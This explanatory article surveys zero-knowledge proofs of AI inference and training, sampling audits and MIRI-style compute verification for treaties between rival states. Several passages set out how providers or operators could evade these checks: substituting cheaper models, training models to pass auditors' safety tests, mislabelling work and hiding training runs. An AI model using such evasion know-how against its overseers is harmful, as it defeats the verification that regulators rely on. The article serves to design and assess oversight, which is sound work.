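The provider first commits to the weights. One commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Each user downloads the commitment (about 6.5 megabytes) once. After answering a request, the provider recomputes the run, records each step and makes a zkSNARK from the record. The user checks this proof against the commitment, the input and the output.

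Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of its parts. Each mixture-of-experts layer sends the token to one of 128 "experts" and to another expert that all tokens share, so about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters are active for each token. FlashProve proves only the active part and gives evidence that the model picked the right expert, without revealing which one. The prover keeps the weights in ordinary memory and loads them onto the GPU in segments, so one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory is enough.

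Proving requests in batches saves more time. A batch of 24 takes about 223 seconds, or just over 9 seconds per request, which gives the headline speed of about 110 tokens per second. Each proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and a user can check it in 17 seconds with 24 processor threads or 21 seconds with one. VerInf's proof was 93.6 gigabytes and took 17.7 hours to check. Some of the speed difference comes from the hardware, but proof size doesn't depend on the machine, and FlashProve's proof is about 5,000 times smaller.

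Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, gives FlashProve's overhead as 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally. 孙 explains that the measured figures were 72 times for a batch of 24 and 94 times at the heaviest load, and that "normally" means only the prefill stage, in which the model reads a text. Writing a long reply takes more GPU time than reading one, so the overhead should be lower relative to the total GPU time of serving such a reply.

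### What a FlashProve proof establishes

Claude, Anthropic's model, helped build FlashProve. Because its design choices can be hard to audit, the team wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The Lean proofs establish that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge, and that a verifier written in Lean accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers.

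That verifier is slow, so most users would run a faster one written in C++, which agreed with the Lean version on every test proof. The tests can't rule out a flaw that only an unusual forgery would trigger, but someone who depends on one important reply could run the slow verifier as well. No formal proof covers the prover's code. A bug there can't make a correct verifier accept a false claim, though it could leak the weights or cause honest proofs to fail. Pogorelec says that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. Someone has to read the Lean statements to check that they express the intended guarantees.

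Even a perfect FlashProve proof covers less than a user might expect. Requests are limited to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, which rules out long documents and most work by AI agents. By default, the proof checks only the output token right after the text it covers, and shows that the model gave this token the highest score. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply and adds no measurable time, but it applies a looser standard. Providers usually pick tokens partly at random to make replies more varied, and Solberg points out that FlashProve doesn't check this sampling. If a provider cuts a reply short, the proof remains valid for the shorter reply.

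The arithmetic is a harder problem because the proof, as with other zkSNARKs, covers a whole-number version of the model, in this case one made from a compressed, 4-bit release. On two sets of text, this version's top-scoring token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 and 9.4 percent of positions. Suppose an honest provider serves the 16-bit model and always picks the top token. At the lower rate, and if the differences are independent, a 100-token reply would fully match the whole-number version less than once in 1,000 times. So the provider has to serve the whole-number version or rely on the looser standard, under which some replies from a similar but cheaper model may also pass.

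Two other systems released in November 2026 make different compromises. Sable also uses a whole-number model, but it proves every token of a reply, the random choices and where the reply ends, for texts of up to 16,384 tokens. Solberg estimates that this costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. The proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open models.

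*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) works with the floating-point model that the provider serves. The provider proves randomly chosen pieces of the computation, and the verifier allows for rounding errors in each piece. This removes the mismatch between the served model and the proved one, but it introduces a large tolerance. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering the tolerance to a tenth of the tokens makes proving take about 6.6 times as much computation. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, even at a less demanding security setting than the one for public proofs.

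Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy FlashProve.

### Proving one reply in a hundred

A provider can make widespread cheating risky for itself by proving only a random sample of its replies, as long as it can't predict which replies will be sampled. Suppose a provider answers a million requests in a day. At midnight it publishes the root hash of a Merkle tree that contains every request and reply, and users check that their own exchanges are in it. An auditor then picks 1 percent of the replies at random and demands proofs. By that point the provider can't replace a cheaper model's reply with a genuine one, and a missing proof counts as a failure.

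Each substituted reply has a 99 percent chance of staying out of the sample. If the provider substituted s replies, the auditor catches at least one with probability

1 − 0.99ˢ

For s = 300, the chance of catching at least one substituted reply is about 95 percent. This chance depends on the number of substituted replies, not their share of the total, so a provider is as likely to be caught substituting 300 replies among a million as 300 among 30,000. If proving a reply takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of normal inference, proving 1 percent of replies takes 0.7 to 0.95 times as much GPU time as serving all of them. That nearly doubles total GPU time by the prefill measure, and adds less if the replies are long.

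Rare substitutions are much harder to catch. With 10 substituted replies, the chance of detection falls to just under 10 percent. To raise it to 95 percent, the provider would have to prove about 26 percent of all replies, at 18 to 25 times the cost of serving. An attacker who alters a single reply has a 99 percent chance of escaping a 1 percent sample. The challenges that South and colleagues propose are better suited to that case, because a user can demand a proof of any reply that seems suspicious. But the proof comes after the user has read the reply, and perhaps after acting on it.

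The calculation also assumes that every substituted reply in the sample fails its proof. FlashProve's default setting checks only one token per reply, so a substitute fails only if that token differs from the real model's. If a cheaper model picks the same token 80 percent of the time, only one in five of the sampled substitutes fails. That lowers the chance of catching a provider that substituted 300 replies from 95 to about 45 percent. An auditor would therefore want proofs that cover whole replies.

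### From a correct score to a safe model

A provider could prove that its model scored 98 percent on a safety test and that the same weights produce every reply, but the model could still be unsafe even though both proofs are valid. South and colleagues describe how a developer could train a model to do well on the particular tests that auditors use, then honestly serve that model.

Commitments help with one version of this problem, where the test questions may have been in the training data. If a provider commits to its weights on Monday and the examiners write their questions on Tuesday, the model can't have trained on those questions, though it may have trained on similar ones. The provider sees the questions when it runs the test, so the examiners can't safely reuse them for its next model. South and colleagues also discuss private tests, where only a hash of the questions is made public.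 They note that a score on a private test means nothing by itself, so the public would have to trust whoever wrote the test, such as a regulator, or get separate proofs of facts about the questions.

Grading is another weak point. A program can check multiple-choice answers against a key, but safety tests often require free-text answers, such as a reply to a request for help with a crime. Another model may then classify the reply as harmful or harmless, in which case the proof has to cover that model's run as well. Even then, the proof would show only that the grading model produced that classification, not that the classification was correct.

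The weights are also only one part of what a customer uses. Song lists ways a provider can change the service without changing the model, such as swapping the hidden instructions that come before each conversation, reducing the amount of reasoning or dropping earlier parts of a long conversation. A provider could test a model with strict instructions and a filter for harmful replies, then serve the same weights without either. Song's scheme also commits the provider to the hidden instructions and the sampling rule, but it doesn't cover whether the results of outside tools are true or what separate models, such as content filters, do. For an AI agent, those tools may matter more than anything in the test, because a model that can't produce a dangerous recipe from memory may find one with a search engine.

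One of Anthropic's suggested uses for FlashProve has the same difficulty. Before releasing code, a developer could prove that a particular model had used at least a million tokens looking for vulnerabilities in it and had found none. Under the current limit, the model would need around 1,000 separate attempts, each covering at most a few pages of code. The developer would also choose the prompts. A proof can show that the model found nothing in all 1,000 attempts, but someone has to read the prompts to judge whether the developer really wanted it to find vulnerabilities.

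## Checking claims about computing power and training

Regulators and treaty partners may care more about what a developer's chips were doing than about what its model answered. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. As Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), regulators currently rely on developers to report this number because there is no technical method for checking it.

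A developer might make any of three claims about its chips:

- A training run followed a declared procedure, with declared data and starting weights.
- A training run used no more than a certain amount of computing power.
- A data centre did nothing except the work its operator declared.

The claim about procedure concerns one computation, so a zero-knowledge proof can in principle settle it. A compute limit is harder to check, because the total is only right if the record includes every step of the run. The claim about the data centre concerns everything its chips did, including unrecorded work, so proofs about individual computations can't settle it, however many there are.

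### Ruling out a hidden training run

Imagine a data centre with 10,000 chips, each of which can do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The operator declares that the chips only run a chatbot, and proves that every reply came from the declared model. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the verified replies explain 60 percent of the chips' capacity. The unexplained 40 percent comes to

0.4 × 10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

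That is enough to train a model above the EU threshold. The proofs could not confirm an operator's claim that the chips were idle at night, when few people use the chatbot, because they would be just as valid if the chips had been training a secret model. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations over a whole year, the operator would have to account for about 92 percent of capacity.

The argument that a verifier needs goes roughly like this:

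1. The verifier knows about all the chips that could take part in a large training run.
2. The verifier can account for nearly all of their working time.
3. The declared work was what the operator said it was.
4. So no large hidden run took place.

Checks at declared data centres would not detect a secret one. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that the basic way to cheat on almost any limit on AI research is to use computing power that nobody effectively monitors. Cryptography can't locate secret data centres, so inspectors and satellites have to. They can miss some chips, as long as those are too few for a large training run.

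Accounting for chips' working time is difficult even in a known data centre. Chips that are generating text often wait for data from memory, so they can be busy all day and still have spare arithmetic capacity. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, suggests two remedies. One is to simulate how much memory and arithmetic the declared work should use and compare this with what the chips produced. The other is to fill spare memory with random data and then demand random pieces of it at short notice, which leaves no room for a hidden model. Filling the working memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes, and filling their drives takes hours. Neither remedy is ready, because work on the simulation is unpublished and nobody has yet shown that response times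 over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

An operator can also mislabel its work, for instance by recording training as inference. The proposed check is to make the operator commit to its records, then re-run a random sample of them. If 3,000 sampled records all pass, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.1 percent of the records are false, however large the data centre is. Sampling can't detect work that left no record, so the records have to come from something the operator doesn't control.

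Even if all three premises are true, honestly declared work can contribute to a hidden run. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and then trains on them according to how well they score. Generating the answers is ordinary inference, so an operator could do it in a monitored data centre and update the weights in a small secret one. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is the use of permitted models for forbidden purposes. The proposed remedy is software, possibly including AI models, that reads a sample of the outputs and looks for forbidden uses. This requires judgement, and a cheat can try to deceive the software.

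### MIRI's design for rival states

Cankaya's design is meant for an agreement between rivals such as the United States and China, each of which has to assume that the other may have tampered with any chip it supplies. It works with existing AI hardware and proceeds as follows:

1. The operator groups its chips into sealed units, perhaps a few hundred chips each for inference. They can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables.
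2. A simple device called a network tap hashes the traffic on each cable and sends the verifier only the hashes. The operator receives the same signal through an optical splitter and recomputes the hashes, to make sure that the tap leaks nothing else.
3. The operator stores the traffic, along with a list of what each stretch of it was, such as a chatbot reply or a file download.
4. The verifier later picks hashes at random. The operator has to enter the matching traffic into a secured environment inside its own building.
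5. At least three computer systems from different supply chains check the traffic against the hashes, re-run the declared work and screen it against the agreed rules. The operator trusts one of the systems, the verifier another and a third party the last.
6. The systems compare their verdicts. Nothing leaves the environment unless they agree, and then both sides receive the same minimal result.

If the operator can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the re-run gives a different output, or the systems' results don't match, the two sides investigate. The verifier could rig a system to leak one bit of information with each false mismatch, so the two sides also agree on how many mismatches to tolerate.

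A re-run has to reproduce the original output exactly, because any allowed variation in the output could carry hidden information. The operator therefore records everything that affects rounding, including the chip type, the software versions and how many requests the chips processed together.

Taps are useless if information can get around them, so guards and sensors monitor who enters the building, what they touch, and whether the servers emit suspicious radio signals or sounds. Cankaya thinks limiting such leaks to kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. That may be enough to prevent the theft of a finished model, because sending 400 billion 4-bit weights at one kilobit per second would take about 50 years.

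The design does not rely on any chip that both sides must trust. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The parts that both sides must trust are mostly optical, such as a splitter made of fused glass fibres, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

The main advantage of taking hashes from the cable, rather than checking an operator's own records, is that the operator can't leave traffic out. It can still do hidden work inside a unit if it finds another way to get the results out. Training is harder to monitor than inference because the chips exchange far more data during training. Either the sealed unit has to grow, possibly to the size of the whole training cluster, or the taps have to handle much faster links.

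Cankaya presents all this as a working draft and asks experts to find its mistakes. He aims for verification equipment that costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent, and takes weeks or months to deploy, but he has not shown that this is achievable. He also leaves open how to install the taps securely and how to tell cheating from a technical fault. The verifier needs to tell them apart because the agreement will collapse if every fault is treated as a violation, and a cheat can blame the equipment if every fault is excused.

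The backup plan is to replace the secured environment with zero-knowledge proofs, if they become practical. No device controlled by the verifier would then handle the operator's data. The taps, guards and sensors would have to stay, because a proof still needs an independent record of what the chips sent and received.

### Proving the training run itself

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* was an early proposal to enforce rules on large training runs by monitoring computing power. Shavit rejected zero-knowledge proofs for this purpose. In a passage that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote, he wrote that the proofs couldn't efficiently handle long sequences of weight updates on models with billions of parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also report that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs for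 training at about 500,000 times.

Researchers have since proved that small pieces of training were computed correctly. VeriLoRA, published in 2026, covers LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computation by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model processes some examples, a backward pass, which calculates how each trained weight should change, and an update. VeriLoRA proves all three for one small batch of examples, on models with up to 13 billion parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that a step on the largest of these, OPT-13B, took about 250 seconds to prove on an A100 GPU. At that speed, proving a 1,000-step fine-tuning run would take 69 hours. That would be practical for a company that had to show how it adapted a model, though the proofs would cover a version of the training that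 uses whole numbers and would need to link each step to the next.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the pre-training of models as large as Llama 3.1 405B, with the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs actually perform. Before training, the developer commits to the procedure, the data and the starting weights. During training, it hashes six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step, while taps record the traffic between servers. It then makes three types of proof:

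- The genesis proof covers one training step from the committed starting weights, on examples that the auditor picks at random from the committed data. It ties the declared procedure to work that the GPUs can really do.
- In-training step proofs cover steps, or parts of steps, that the auditor picks from the run. They show that the values match the earlier hashes and, where servers exchanged them, the recorded traffic.
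- The ex-ante attestation commits the developer to limits before training starts, and each step proof then checks them. For a compute limit, the proof carries a running total:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + operations in step t, where F(t) ≤ the declared limit

A developer could try to keep this total low by training a larger model, running more steps or using more data than it declared. A larger model would not match the committed weights or the declared layers, and extra steps would show up in the traffic between servers. If the developer used α times as much data as it declared, Q random checks would catch it with probability 1 − α^(−Q). A 99 percent chance of catching it takes two checks if it used ten times the declared data, and seven if it used twice as much. These checks cover only the run that the auditor is watching, so the total would not include a separate run on other chips.

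Freivalds' check, the usual shortcut for verifying a matrix product AB = C, compares A(Br) with Cr for a random vector r. In floating-point arithmetic the two would round differently, so the check would reject correct results. The auditor instead verifies 4,605 randomly chosen entries of each product. If at least 1 percent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is at most about 10⁻²⁰, but if only one entry in a million is wrong, the chance of catching an error is less than half a percent.

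Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their method would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training. Most of this comes from making the GPUs give exactly repeatable results, which slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 percent in their tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. Proofs add little to the total only because the auditor asks for so few. In their example of a $100 million run with 100,000 steps, each step costs $1,000 on average, but a proof of a full step costs about $14,000 and takes 1,024 GPUs seven hours. They budget for ten such proofs and 10,600 smaller checks, which together cost $326,000. Comparing their overhead with the earlier figure of 500,000 times is therefore misleading if that figure was for proving a whole run.

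They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or by mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. Before that, researchers would have to solve thirteen open problems:

| Area | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Proofs | A shortcut for floating-point matrix products; fewer equations per multiplication; a proof of the backward pass |
| Repeatable results | A faster repeatable version of the attention calculation; support for different makes of GPU |
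| Hardware | An open tap for very fast links; matching traffic to the values in the model; observing traffic between GPUs in one server; telling hardware errors from cheating |
| Scope | Mixture-of-experts models; reinforcement learning; training across several data centres |
| Software | Converting ordinary training code into a declared procedure |

The riskiest part of the protocol is the proof of the backward pass. Nobody has made one for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic, and the target is a model with only a million parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that failure would force them to redesign the protocol, so the "is possible" in their title is premature. They also expect 100 to 1,000 undetected hardware errors in a run of this size, which is a serious problem because a cheat could pass off deliberate changes as hardware errors. Many leading models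 fall outside the initial scope because they use mixture-of-experts designs, long reinforcement learning or both.

### Provable inference and pacing rules

In November 2026, Anthropic suggested that proofs of inference could form part of a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing rules, which would delay the development of more capable systems. Two months earlier, in *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) had rated twenty ways of governing AI at the inference stage and placed zero-knowledge proofs in the category "Requires R&D", meaning that key components are missing and deployment is roughly five to ten years away. Ansari found no provider offering such proofs and put their cost orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability. Ansari rated none of the twenty methods adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, the adversary a treaty would have to deal with.

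The disagreement is partly due to timing, since Ansari's evidence about providers is from May 2026, before FlashProve was released. But FlashProve is not a commercial service either, so the finding that no provider offers these proofs would probably still be true.

The larger difference is the number of proofs needed. Proving every reply is commercially hopeless, as Ansari says. But an inspector who needs only 3,000 proofs per audit could get them in about 48 GPU-hours at FlashProve's single-request speed. The hypothetical 10,000-chip data centre has 240,000 GPU-hours available every day.

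FlashProve also made it practical to check thousands of proofs. By 孙's figures, checking 3,000 of them one after another would take about 14 hours, compared with six years for VerInf. For spot checks, the computation that proofs require is therefore no longer the main obstacle, but the short request limit and the whole-number arithmetic remain obstacles. FlashProve doesn't produce proofs of training, and it can't reveal work that an operator never declared.

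It could therefore help most with a rule that allows only inference from approved models. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) warns against relying entirely on such rules. The alternative is to check that training stays within agreed limits, which is arguably harder but would let some training continue. Lifland proposes starting with regular reports, verified by outside auditors, of how much computing power each company uses for AI research, safety research and serving customers. Verifying those reports would require the same accounting for undeclared work as verifying a ban on training.

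David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, surveyed the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification* and concluded that the tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to confirm it. Better verification would allow the data centres to reopen.
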